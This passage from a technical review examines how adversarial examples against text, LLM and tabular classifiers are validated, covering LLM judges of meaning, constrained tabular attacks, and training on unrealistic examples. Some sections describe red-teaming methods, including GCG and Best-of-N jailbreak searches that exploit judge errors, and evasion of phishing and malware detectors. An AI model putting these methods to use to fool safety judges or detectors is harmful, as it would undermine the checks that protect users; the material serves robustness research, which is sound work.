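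SPE still let through many bad examples. People rejected 30% to 58% of its successful texts, depending on the dataset. The pass mark was also lenient. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 were enough to pass, even though two of the five annotators disagreed that the texts were similar.

The score of 0.95 for "tasty" suggests that SPE partly measures whether two texts express the same sentiment. This is useful for classifying sentiment but may not help with other tasks. SPE's largest advantage was on Yelp reviews, and one of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. Training on labels also does not always help. InferSent was trained on labelled sentence pairs but evidently did not learn from those labels to distinguish the two governments.

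For adversarial training, rASR can favour the wrong attack because it doesn't penalise the invalid texts an attack produces. On film-review sentences, TextFooler had an rASR of 61.4% with SPE and 11.8% with SPE plus the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues had fitted to human ratings. But people accepted only 69% of the successful texts from the looser attack, compared with 94% from the stricter one. Training on every successful text from the looser attack would therefore provide more valid examples, but also a much larger share of invalid ones.

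### Grammar and fluency

Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool count errors before and after an attack. They can catch "A children is unionists in the water", but not a change of meaning from "The soup was good" to "The soup was bad", because both sentences are grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the checkers also miss errors that people notice.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

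PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(w_t | the words before w_t) )

Here p is the probability the model gives to each of the n words. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Odd wording raises the perplexity, but so do rare names and technical terms.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) altered questions that language models had to answer from a supplied passage. Against the same model, one attack produced questions with an average perplexity of 133 on one dataset and 9,420 on another. A fixed perplexity limit would have accepted or rejected questions largely according to the dataset.

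Another of their attacks appends up to three tokens to a question. In one example it added only the letter "A", and the model responded as if the question were multiple choice. This attack had the lowest perplexity of the five in 13 of 15 comparisons, although a reader would notice the stray letter at once.

The 2026 word-substitution attack LBA, by Guo and colleagues, combines these measures. It searches for texts with few changed words, high USE similarity, few new grammatical errors and low GPT-2 perplexity. Its developers then compare it with other attacks on the same four measures, so its lead partly reflects what it was built to optimise. (As printed, the perplexity term in its search formula rewards higher perplexity, which is probably a slip.)

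Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the altered texts and mark whether it fully understood each one. On news texts, GPT-4o chose the original label for 73% to 87%, depending on the attack, but marked only 9.68% to 15.51% as fully understood. On the same dataset, none of the attacks increased the number of grammatical errors by more than 2.61%. Either the grammar checker missed most of what was wrong, or GPT-4o's standard for full understanding was very strict. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o marked the unaltered texts as fully understood, which would help show which explanation is right.

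### Asking a language model whether the meaning is the same

GPT-4o and ten human volunteers chose the original label for film reviews at similar rates, differing by at most about four percentage points, although the texts GPT-4o labelled and those the volunteers labelled came from attacks with different query limits. Similar rates do not prove agreement on individual texts. If a person and a model each chose the original label for 66% of the same set of texts, they could still disagree on up to 68% of them.

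A measure that compares verdicts text by text is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same proportion of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters agree on 84% of texts. If both say "yes" half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.68. If both say "yes" 80% of the time, p_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.50.

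Sharma and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, chosen partly for its low cost, to judge whether an altered question was equivalent to the original. To count as equivalent, the two questions had to entail each other and have the same correct answer. Two annotators applied the same rules to 150 examples. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.680 between the model and one annotator, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators.

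The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it can stand in for an annotator on texts like these, but two annotators with a kappa of 0.634 still disagree fairly often, on roughly 18% of texts if each accepts about half.

Precision, the share of texts the judge accepts that a person also accepts, matters more for training data. It was 81.5% measured against one annotator and 89.3% against the other. Together, the first annotator's figures imply that this person considered half the examples equivalent and that the judge accepted a fifth of the rest.

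*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service that makes small changes to texts, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to test whether a model's answers stay stable. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning, but did not compare its judgments with people's. Tran also measured the pairs' edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, scaled by length. This measure helps rule out that the judge answered "same" only because hardly anything had changed.

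Edit distance cannot show whether the judge was right. In the soup example, replacing "good" with "bad" takes three edits and replacing it with "nice" takes four, so the word with the opposite meaning counts as the smaller change. Tran also tested changes that deliberately altered the content, for example by adding hidden instructions. The judge labelled 15% of these as having the same meaning on average, compared with 67% of the changes meant to preserve meaning. That is a useful check, but an added instruction is easier to notice than a subtle change of meaning.

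In one of Tran's examples, the judge rated "What is the capital of France" as having the same meaning as its altered version, a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which looks like an error. All 313 pairs came from six original texts, and Tran presents the results as a demonstration rather than a validated ranking.

### When most candidates are invalid

A judge's precision depends on the share of valid texts among those it checks. Suppose 20% of an attack's candidates are valid and the judge is right 85% of the time on both valid and invalid texts. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 17 of the 20 valid ones and 12 of the 80 invalid ones. Its precision is therefore 17 out of 29, or 59%.

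| Share of candidates that are valid | Precision, judge right 85% of the time | Precision, judge right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 5% | 23% | 50% |

If a check's precision is measured on a sample with equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, the figure will be too high for an attack whose candidates are mostly invalid. Attacks tend to produce invalid candidates because they keep texts that change the model's answer, and changing a text's meaning is often an easy way to do that.

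Valid candidates can be rare, as Sharma and colleagues found with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to replace single tokens. They kept only texts whose sentence vectors were close enough to the original's, then passed the successful ones to the judge. With a minimum similarity of 0.99, the judge rejected 75% of the successes against one model and 80% against another. (The paper prints 60% and 67%, which are shares of all the questions.) With lower minimums, the judge rejected about 85% or more. Each test seems to have used only 12 to 15 questions, judging by the proportions.

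The judge's errors also vary with the kind of text. One annotator's verdicts imply that it wrongly accepted a fifth of the invalid texts in the validation sample. At the lower minimums, it accepted less than a fifth of all the candidates here, valid or not, which suggests that it wrongly accepted a smaller share of the invalid ones. GCG's texts were often garbled, so they were probably easier to reject than fluent paraphrases with a slightly different meaning.

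### Searching until something passes

Searching makes the problem worse because an attack can keep trying on texts that have no valid adversarial example. Suppose half the candidates are valid for 40% of the original texts, and none are valid for the other 60%. As before, 20% of all candidates are valid and the judge is right 85% of the time.

| | One candidate per text | Search until the judge accepts one |
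|---|---|---|
| Reported attack success rate | 29% | 100% |
| Originals with an accepted, valid example | 17% | 34% |
| Precision | 59% | 34% |

The extra attempts double the number of valid examples, but they also produce an invalid example for every text with no valid candidates. A judge that is right 95% of the time would raise the final precision only to 38%. Such a judge would also lengthen the search, because an attack on a text with no valid candidates would take 20 attempts on average instead of about seven.

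This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge may instead reject the same kind of change every time, which would protect it against repeated attempts. But an attack that uses the judge's verdicts as feedback can learn which changes the judge accepts. In one attack that Sharma and colleagues tested, a language model rewrites each question up to 50 times and incurs a large penalty whenever the judge labels a version non-equivalent. The same judge model apparently also does the final scoring.

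Some of the published examples may not keep the original meaning. "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became a question about companies that compete with it "and belong to the same industry", which adds a condition. In another, "the total number of shares" became "the total number per share", and the model replied that it could not answer, which may well be the right answer to the new question.

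*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit in a related field, gives a stronger warning. It tested models that judge whether an attack has made a language model give a harmful answer. Its error rates do not transfer to judges of meaning, because it measured harm rather than preserved meaning. But the audited models also had a good record on ordinary test data before researchers applied them to the results of attacks.

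People labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. This does not show that judges are no better than chance in general, because an automatic judge had already removed most of the obviously harmless answers. But the flagged answers are the ones a study would report as successful attacks.

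The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives it many chances to be wrongly counted as successful by a judge. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. This is the same correction as rASR, applied to harm instead of meaning.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

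### What a study should report about its judge

The most useful figure is the judge's precision on the attack's final output, meaning the share of accepted texts that people also consider valid. A study can estimate it by having people label a random sample of accepted texts for each attack and dataset, since the share of valid candidates varies across attacks and datasets. It can then multiply the reported success rate by this precision to estimate how often the attack succeeds with a valid text.

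If 59% of accepted texts are valid, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 370 human labels, and estimating it to within ten takes about 90. People also need to label some rejected texts, because a judge can achieve high precision by accepting only trivial edits.

Kappa is a useful addition if the study also reports the share of texts that each rater accepted and how far the annotators agreed with each other. The study should mix in unaltered texts to measure the normal rate of disagreement, and known opposites, such as a sentence with "good" changed to "bad", to check whether the judge notices a reversal. The final judge should be a different model from the one used in the search, preferably one trained differently, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

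The study should also give the exact question that people and the judge answered. For adversarial training, that question should be whether the original label is still correct, because a text's meaning and its correct label can each change without the other.

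## Checking altered tables and network traffic against explicit rules

People can write down many of the conditions that a valid table record must meet, and a program can then test them exactly. For a loan record, the rules might be:

- Range: the term lies between 12 and 72 months.
- Whole numbers: the term has no fraction of a month.
- Categories: the applicant has exactly one employment status.
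- Fixed features: an attacker cannot change the applicant's age.
- Relations: the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the term and the interest rate.

An attack can easily clip a value to its range, round it, pick a single category or leave a column unchanged. Preserving relations between columns is harder, because a change to one column requires a matching change in another.

### An impossible loan within a 1% budget

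For a loan of P at a monthly interest rate r over n months, the instalment is

M = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A loan of 10,000 euros over 36 months at 1% a month requires an instalment of 332.14. Suppose the gradient shows that a larger loan and a smaller instalment would both raise the model's loss. Changing each column by 1% in that direction gives a loan of 10,100 and an instalment of 328.82, but a loan of 10,100 requires 335.46. A borrower who paid 328.82 a month would still owe about 286 euros after the last payment, so no lender could have issued this loan on these terms.

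A smaller budget doesn't solve the problem. With steps of 0.01%, the instalment is still 7 cents too low. The possible loans form a surface in the space of all records, so a sphere of any radius around a loan consists almost entirely of impossible records. Adaptive neighbourhoods and the half-distance rule change only the radius, so neither can prevent impossible records.

### Penalties, repairs and restricted searches

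One way to respect a relation is to penalise violations during the attack. The attack then maximises

L(x + δ) − w · |instalment − required instalment|

In the example, the violation is 6.64 euros. If w is small, the attack allows the violation in order to fool the model, whereas if w is large, it mostly corrects the arithmetic. The violation may never reach zero in either case.

A program can also let the attack finish and then repair the record. It could raise the instalment to 335.46 or lower the loan to 9,900, but each repair reverses one of the two changes meant to fool the model. It could lower the interest rate to about 0.88% a month, but that changes the rate by nearly 12%, and the budget is 1%. Extending the term doesn't work, because the figures would require 36.9 months.

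The remaining option is to search only among valid records. The attack would change the amount, term or rate and then recalculate the instalment. This works well if someone knows the formula. When many rules overlap, the attack may have no column it can change freely, and a program that tries candidates and discards the invalid ones can be slow or find nothing.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks of these kinds on three tables. The first describes websites that may be phishing pages, the second describes bank clients who may buy a product, and the third is a census table used to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. The percentages below are the share of records that both fooled a neural network and satisfied a set of rules derived from the data.

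| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (C-PGD) | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary PGD, then repair | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| Genetic search (MoEvA2) | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

The penalised attack fooled the network on at least 99% of records in every table, but most of those records broke a rule. On the bank data, repairing the records PGD produced cut its success rate from 100% to 30.9%. The genetic search treated rule violations as one of several scores to reduce, so it could still produce invalid records, and the comparison includes no search strictly limited to valid ones.

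The comparison probably understates how effective a penalty can be. PGD and C-PGD had a budget of 100 on rescaled columns, which is effectively no limit, while CaFA could change a number by only a thirtieth of its range. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose each attack's settings for the best result, but a record changed that much is unlikely to satisfy rules learned from real data.

### CaFA step by step

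CaFA combines structural limits, a cost for each feature and a final repair:

1. Before the attack, a program searches the training data for rules that almost all records obey. It tolerates violations of up to 1%, so that a few faulty records don't hide a useful rule. CaFA keeps the 5,000 rules that rank highest for brevity, support in the data and few violations.
2. A version of PGD called TabPGD alters the record. Each step moves a number in proportion to the range R_i of its column, and the total change may not exceed R_i/30. The program rounds whole-number columns and keeps every value within its range. For a categorical column, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and selects the category with the largest total.
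3. CaFA scores each changed column by g_i · δ_i / R_i, where g_i is the gradient and δ_i the change. It freezes the column with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again, for up to 30 rounds. This idea comes from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the number of changed features.
4. If the record breaks a mined rule, a logic solver looks for new values that satisfy all the rules. It may change up to half the columns, starting with those that the rules constrain least, and CaFA uses binary search to keep the number small.

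In the loan table described earlier, a thirtieth of the range is 3,300 euros or two months, depending on the column, which is slightly more than the usual image budget would allow. The limit does not apply to categories, so one step can change an applicant's job from civil servant to self-employed builder.

The table shows what happened before and after the repair in step 4.

| Dataset | Model fooled, before | Rules kept, before | Both, before | Model fooled, after | Rules kept, after | Both, after |
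|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| Income | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

Repair made many records valid but also undid many successful attacks. It helped CaFA more than ordinary PGD, presumably because CaFA's records had changed less and needed fewer corrections. Without step 3, the final success rate was higher on phishing pages (67.0%) and about the same on the other tables. But the successful phishing records then had an average of 5.5 of their ten columns changed, instead of 3.1.

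Some of these successes may not be adversarial examples, because the printed formula doesn't exclude records that the network misclassified before any change. Those records made up about 11% of the bank data and 14% of the income data.

### How good are the mined rules?

CaFA's rules are denial constraints, which list combinations of facts that cannot hold together when a program compares two records. For loans, one such rule might be

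not (amount ≥ amount′ and term = term′ and rate = rate′ and instalment < instalment′)

where the primes mark a stored loan. In words, a loan that is at least as large as another on the same terms cannot have a smaller instalment. Compared with the stored loan of 10,000 at 332.14, the altered loan of 10,100 at 328.82 breaks this rule. A loan of 10,100 at 333.00 does not, although it is also impossible. The program would need another stored loan to reject it, such as one of 10,050 at 333.80. To save time, CaFA checks each rule against only one stored record, and its rules compare each column only with the same column in another record. They can therefore limit the instalment but cannot state the formula for it.

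Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of the rules by completeness, the share of real test records that satisfy all the rules, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. For the bank table, the 5,000 rules were 88.3% complete and 75.1% sound, so they rejected nearly one in eight real client records and accepted about a quarter of the broken ones.

The researchers altered records to violate four rules that earlier work had identified by hand. One rule is a matter of logic, since a client the bank never contacted cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign. Another requires every student to be single and no older than 35. This holds for 99.8% of the relevant records, but a student can be married and 40. A test that uses rules like the second partly measures whether records are typical, and it can reject valid records that a model should handle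 correctly.

The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of attack. Valiant's algorithm, an older rule-mining method, produced 51,000 rules for the bank table, but they caught only 7.9% of the broken records. CaFA succeeded on 87.8% of bank records under those rules and 27.3% under the denial constraints. A success rate for "feasible" attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many impossible records pass its rules.

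Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build 11 altered phishing pages by hand, and succeeded with up to about 55% of them. In one case, they lengthened the web address from 112 to 113 characters, removed one of its digits and added an email function to a part of the code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector missed it. Enforcing the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The rules missed some relations between types of link, such as that the shares of empty and external links cannot add up to more than 100%.

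### A separate budget for each column

CaFA's limit depends only on the range of each column. In 2021, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used a more general limit for adversarial training:

‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε

The matrix Ω stretches or shrinks the allowed region. If Ω is diagonal, each column gets its own budget, and a larger entry means a smaller budget. Erdemir and colleagues gave larger budgets to columns that correlate strongly with the label or contribute most to the model's output. They also tried a mask that freezes columns an attacker cannot change.

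Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns:

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ ε²

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Suppose loan amount and instalment, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 is a change of length 1.03, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is a change of length 4.47. A budget of 1.03 allows each column to change by 1 when they move together, but only by 0.23 when they move in opposite directions. This makes the impossible loan less likely but doesn't exclude it, because small opposing changes still fit the budget.

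When Erdemir and colleagues compared training methods, they matched the average length of the changes, which the iris experiment did not do. They altered only samples from the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as malware or spam.

In the malware test, an attack modified real PDF files. A network with ordinary training detected 11.1% of the altered files. Training with a uniform budget raised this to 87.4%, and training with the correlation-based budget raised it to 92.9%. Clean accuracy was almost equal for the two budgets (97.6% and 97.8%). On Windows programs, every non-uniform budget beat the uniform one at every size tested.

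The credit result is weaker. The dataset covers 1,000 German loan applicants, and the test used 155 altered records of applicants who were bad credit risks. Non-uniform budgets again did better than uniform ones at every budget size, but all the plotted detection rates lie roughly between 62% and 70%, a difference of about 12 of the 155 records.

For spam accounts on Twitter, the advantage was sometimes large. These are the shares of altered accounts that the networks still detected:

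| Average change in training | FGSM at 0.5, uniform | FGSM at 0.5, correlation-based | Carlini-Wagner, uniform | Carlini-Wagner, correlation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.1% | 28.7% | 38.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.5 | 27.1% | 43.9% | 50.1% | 55.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.2% | 81.3% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| 1.5 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 59.7% | 73.0% |

Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the correlation-based budget in every row.

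Erdemir and colleagues place a region of the same shape and size around every record, while adaptive neighbourhoods set a budget for each sample and so place spheres of different sizes. A program could combine the two by measuring all distances as ‖Ω(x_i − x_j)‖₂, setting each record's budget ε_i to half the distance to its nearest neighbour of another class, and requiring ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε_i. Regions around different classes would still not overlap. With the Mahalanobis distance, the result also wouldn't depend on whether the term is in months or years. Erdemir and colleagues did not vary ε between records, so their results do not show whether this would help.

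Giving larger budgets to columns that predict the label makes sense for imitating an attacker, who will change whatever affects the model most. But it also raises the risk that the original label will no longer be correct for the altered example. If income is the best sign that an applicant will repay, a large change to income is also the most likely to turn a good risk into a bad one.

### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on eleven tables

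He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran five standard attacks on four kinds of model and 11 datasets, with every numerical column scaled from 0 to 1. They increased the budget until the success rate levelled off, which for FGSM and PGD was most often at 0.3. In the loan table, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 18 months and 29,700 euros, about nine times CaFA's limit.

FGSM was often as effective as PGD. On several purely numerical tables, including one of particle-physics measurements and one of speech sounds, their success rates were nearly identical at every budget. The altered records were often far from normal, however. He and colleagues counted a record as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeded a statistical threshold:

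| Dataset | FGSM, PGD and a similar attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | about 100% | 14% to 34% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 100% | 6% to 9% |
| Electricity | 60% to 88% | 2% to 9% |

An outlier test can flag a possible loan and miss an impossible one. He and colleagues checked no rules about relations between columns, so these figures measure how unusual the records were, not how many were invalid.

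The Carlini-Wagner attack stayed closest to the original records, as expected, since it minimises the change. Its average L2 change on the Adult data was at most 0.13, compared with 0.64 or more for FGSM and PGD. But its success rate varied widely, and on some tables it barely beat random noise. The settings may partly explain this, because He et al. allowed 10 rounds of 10 steps for each record, a tiny fraction of what Carlini and Wagner used for images.

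The benchmark also appears to exaggerate the difference between PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative that omits PGD's random start. On a breast-cancer table with 30 columns, the average L2 change against one model was 2.11 for PGD and 0.34 for BIM. The stated budget of 0.3 per column allows an L2 change of at most 1.64, so PGD must have used a larger one. An appendix lists individually chosen budgets of 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM in this case, which would explain the gap, though He and colleagues attribute it to the way PGD searches.

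PGD was the only attack on neural networks that regularly changed category columns, and it altered about half of them. This is probably a side effect of its random start. In the usual encoding, each category has a column containing 0 or 1. The random noise pushes about half of the zeros below 0, and clipping returns them to 0. The other half end up slightly above 0, so a person's record could contain 1 for married and 0.2 for divorced.

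He and colleagues rank DeepFool, another attack that looks for a small change, as the best compromise between success and subtlety. Their combined score is less demanding than they intend, because it is a harmonic mean of four measures on which low values are good, and a harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value. Scores of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of about 0.04, so one excellent result can outweigh three poor ones.

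### Network traffic and adaptive perturbation patterns

In intrusion detection, each record describes a flow of data between two computers. João Vitorino and colleagues developed the adaptive perturbation pattern method (A2PM) for such records. It uses no gradients. It learns from clean records which values and combinations of categories occur in each class, then changes a record according to those patterns. The user sets how strongly it may change each number and how often it should change the categories.

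*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared A2PM with three attacks from image research on 1,000 network flows. Each flow had two numerical features (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (the protocol and the connection state). The classifier was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and supplies no gradients, so the study could not run Carlini-Wagner. It also did not include FGSM or PGD. Its findings about rules may still apply to these untested attacks.

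The researchers ran each image attack in its original form and then with a repair step that rounded integer fields to whole numbers and kept only the largest value in each category.

| Attack | Answers changed, original | Answers changed, repaired | Time, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 seconds |
| Zeroth-order optimisation | 0% | 0% | 2 seconds |
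| A2PM | – | 89.2% (no repair needed) | 0.17 seconds |

The original version of HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that may contain only 0 or 1. A2PM changed more of the model's predictions than any other attack and took a fraction of a second. Vitorino also co-wrote this comparison, which covers one model, one dataset and four features, so an independent test would be useful.

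Silva and colleagues combine the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100 and give less weight to unrealistic records. In the worst case, the classifier scored 73 with the original image attacks and 13 with the repaired attacks and A2PM. They present this as a warning that unsuitable attacks can make a model look robust. The warning is fair, but most of the difference comes from adding A2PM, since by their formula the repaired attacks alone would give 55.5.

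Their test of realism is also lenient. Replacing one category with another counts as a distance of 2, and the study gives full credit for distances up to about 4. An attack can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state and still receive full credit. The typical distance for the repaired HopSkipJump attack was 4.0, which suggests that it usually changed both. The repair also treats the two columns separately, so it could pair the UDP protocol, which has no connections, with a connection state that exists only under TCP. Silva and colleagues leave rules about such dependencies to future work.

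### Valid records in the wrong class

An altered record can satisfy every rule and still belong to a different class from the original. Suppose the attack raises the 10,000-euro loan by 3,300 euros, CaFA's limit in this table, and calculates the new instalment correctly. The monthly payment rises from 332.14 to 441.75 euros, and a borrower who could afford the first amount might default on the second. If the model's prediction changes from "will repay" to "will default", a rule-based test counts this as a successful attack, even though the new prediction may be correct.

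The same problem affects the income table. CaFA may change a person's occupation, and a person with a different occupation may earn more or less. Its 32.4% success rate on that table counts records that satisfy the rules and fool the network, without checking whether the original income class would still be correct. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues found that few studies of attacks on tables consider this.

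Measures of realism can give higher scores to records whose labels have changed. Erdemir and colleagues treat altered spam accounts as more realistic when they lie closer to legitimate accounts. A clever spammer would aim for that resemblance, but an account that resembles a legitimate one in every respect might be legitimate, in which case the spam label is wrong.

Rules preserve the label best when the class depends on something the attack doesn't change. For example, changing the length of a phishing page's address doesn't change its label if the page still sends passwords to a criminal. Erdemir and colleagues studied attacks that add bytes to malware without altering what it does, and found that these affected only three groups of features. Freezing all other features during training keeps the changes to each record close to those a malicious program could undergo and still work.

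An attack can't hold fixed the features that determine repayment, because repayment may depend on every column in the record. A per-sample budget could at least limit how far the attack moves among valid records. If the most similar applicant who defaulted had borrowed 11,500 euros on the same terms, the half-distance rule would stop the attack at 10,750 euros, with an instalment of 357.05 euros. Every loan up to that point would be arithmetically correct and at least as close to the repaid loan as to the default. The bank never lent this applicant 10,750 euros, so nobody knows whether they would have kept up the payments.

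## Whether training on invalid examples still helps

An invalid example is a poor test of a model, but it might still be useful in training. If a model can learn to resist realistic attacks from unrealistic examples, training could skip much of the work of enforcing rules and checking meanings, which could save a lot of time. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that it took 45 seconds to produce an altered malware file that still ran, but only 0.002 seconds to produce an altered row of malware features, which may not correspond to any file.

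Training on altered inputs can improve a model in several ways, which papers often report together:

- Clean accuracy rises because more varied data keep the model from relying on accidents of the original training set. This effect is called regularisation.
- The model resists the attack that produced the training examples.
- The model resists valid attacks of other kinds.

Training can produce one of these gains without the others. In Morgan's iris experiment, for example, random changes improved the score on clean data but gave almost no protection. A bank or an email provider mainly needs resistance to other valid attacks, because it can't choose the method its attackers use.

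### Impossible inputs and wrong labels

The loan of 10,100 euros is impossible, so if a training program labels it "will repay", the label can't be wrong about any real applicant. The example uses up capacity and may also shift the model's answers on similar real loans. Any such shift is towards the label of the real loan the example came from, which is usually right for loans close by.

The larger loan of 13,300 euros obeys the rules, so a wrong label on it teaches the model the wrong answer for a record that a bank could receive. In an example from the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack changes an applicant's status from employed to unemployed, which can cause the same problem because the bank may now be right to refuse the loan.

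Impossible examples can even protect a model against possible ones. The valid changes within a budget are only some of all the changes within it, so

max over valid δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A model whose loss stays low throughout the perturbation sphere around an input resists every valid attack inside that sphere, even if it was trained on invalid examples. This argument fails if realistic attacks fall outside the sphere or if the training attack misses the worst points in it. It also fails if the sphere contains valid inputs from another class, because a low loss on those inputs means the model misclassifies them.

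### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on cheap examples or on realistic ones, then attacked them with a realistic method. They did this for three tasks:

- Text classification: the cheap attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack was TextFooler.
- Botnet detection, which means recognising the traffic of computers that criminals control remotely: the cheap attack was PGD. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one feature and then adjusts the features that depend on it.
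- Windows malware detection: the cheap attack was again PGD. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

The table shows robust accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Data | Ordinary training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
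| AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On text, training on typos helped a little, and training on realistic examples from TextFooler helped more. TextFooler training also protected against PWWS, another synonym attack, raising robust accuracy on the tweets from 18.5% to 45.0%. Typo training raised it to 28.0%, and still helped less than TextFooler when extended from five epochs to as many as 20. The paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, but on the tweets it fell by 3.9 percentage points after training on typos and by 2.6 after training on TextFooler.

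The text experiment compares unrealistic examples with realistic ones more than wrong labels with right ones. A reader can tell that "pKorly" means "poorly", so the typo examples probably keep their labels at least as well as TextFooler's. They count as unrealistic because a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful ones, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. The realistic attacks used their usual loose limits, under which human readers often find that the meaning has changed. Some of the measured robustness may therefore consist of the model keeping a label that no longer fits.

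The botnet result is the best evidence for adversarial training that uses less compute. None of PGD's examples obeyed the known rules for network traffic, while all of FENCE's did, yet both kinds of training gave complete protection against FENCE. PGD training also lowered AUC on clean data less than FENCE training did. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random botnet record higher than a random normal one. On Virut, it fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training.

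However, the attacks altered only botnet records, so a detector that raised an alarm for every record would also have scored 100%. AUC doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't depend on the detector's alarm threshold. The study would also need to report false alarms.

For malware, only training on AIMED's examples helped. It raised robust accuracy to 95.2% and clean accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on examples from the genetic search MoEvA2, all of which obeyed the written rules for malware features. Robust accuracy was then 75.8%, slightly below the starting point, so obeying the rules was not enough. Using 6,000 examples that took little compute to generate, instead of 1,500, made no difference. AIMED was the only realistic attack used to test the malware detector, and it was also the attack used in training, so the gain in robustness may not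 extend to other attacks.

### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by comparing where the attacks move an input. They measured whether the cheap and realistic attacks change it in the same direction, using cosine similarity. They also measured how far each attack goes, which they call its aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x_nn − x‖

Here x′ is the altered input and x_nn is the nearest correctly classified original example of the class the attacker wants. For text, both were measured in the model's last layer.

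| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (two datasets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The two botnet attacks moved records in nearly the same direction, and both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 the most. AIMED moved files in a different direction and much further. This fits the argument about spheres, because training on examples near the original files leaves the model unprotected far from them.

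The explanation is plausible, but the training procedures also differed. The botnet detector received new PGD examples throughout training, while the researchers retrained the malware detector, a random forest, on a fixed set. A random forest has no gradients, so they made the PGD examples by attacking a separate neural network. Those examples may not have fooled the forest even before retraining.

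Direction and distance also don't explain why typos gave only partial protection on text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's examples cover more of the space, and report that their dispersion score is 71.7% higher for positive film reviews. But that score is a sum of distances, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher score even if its examples are no more spread out.

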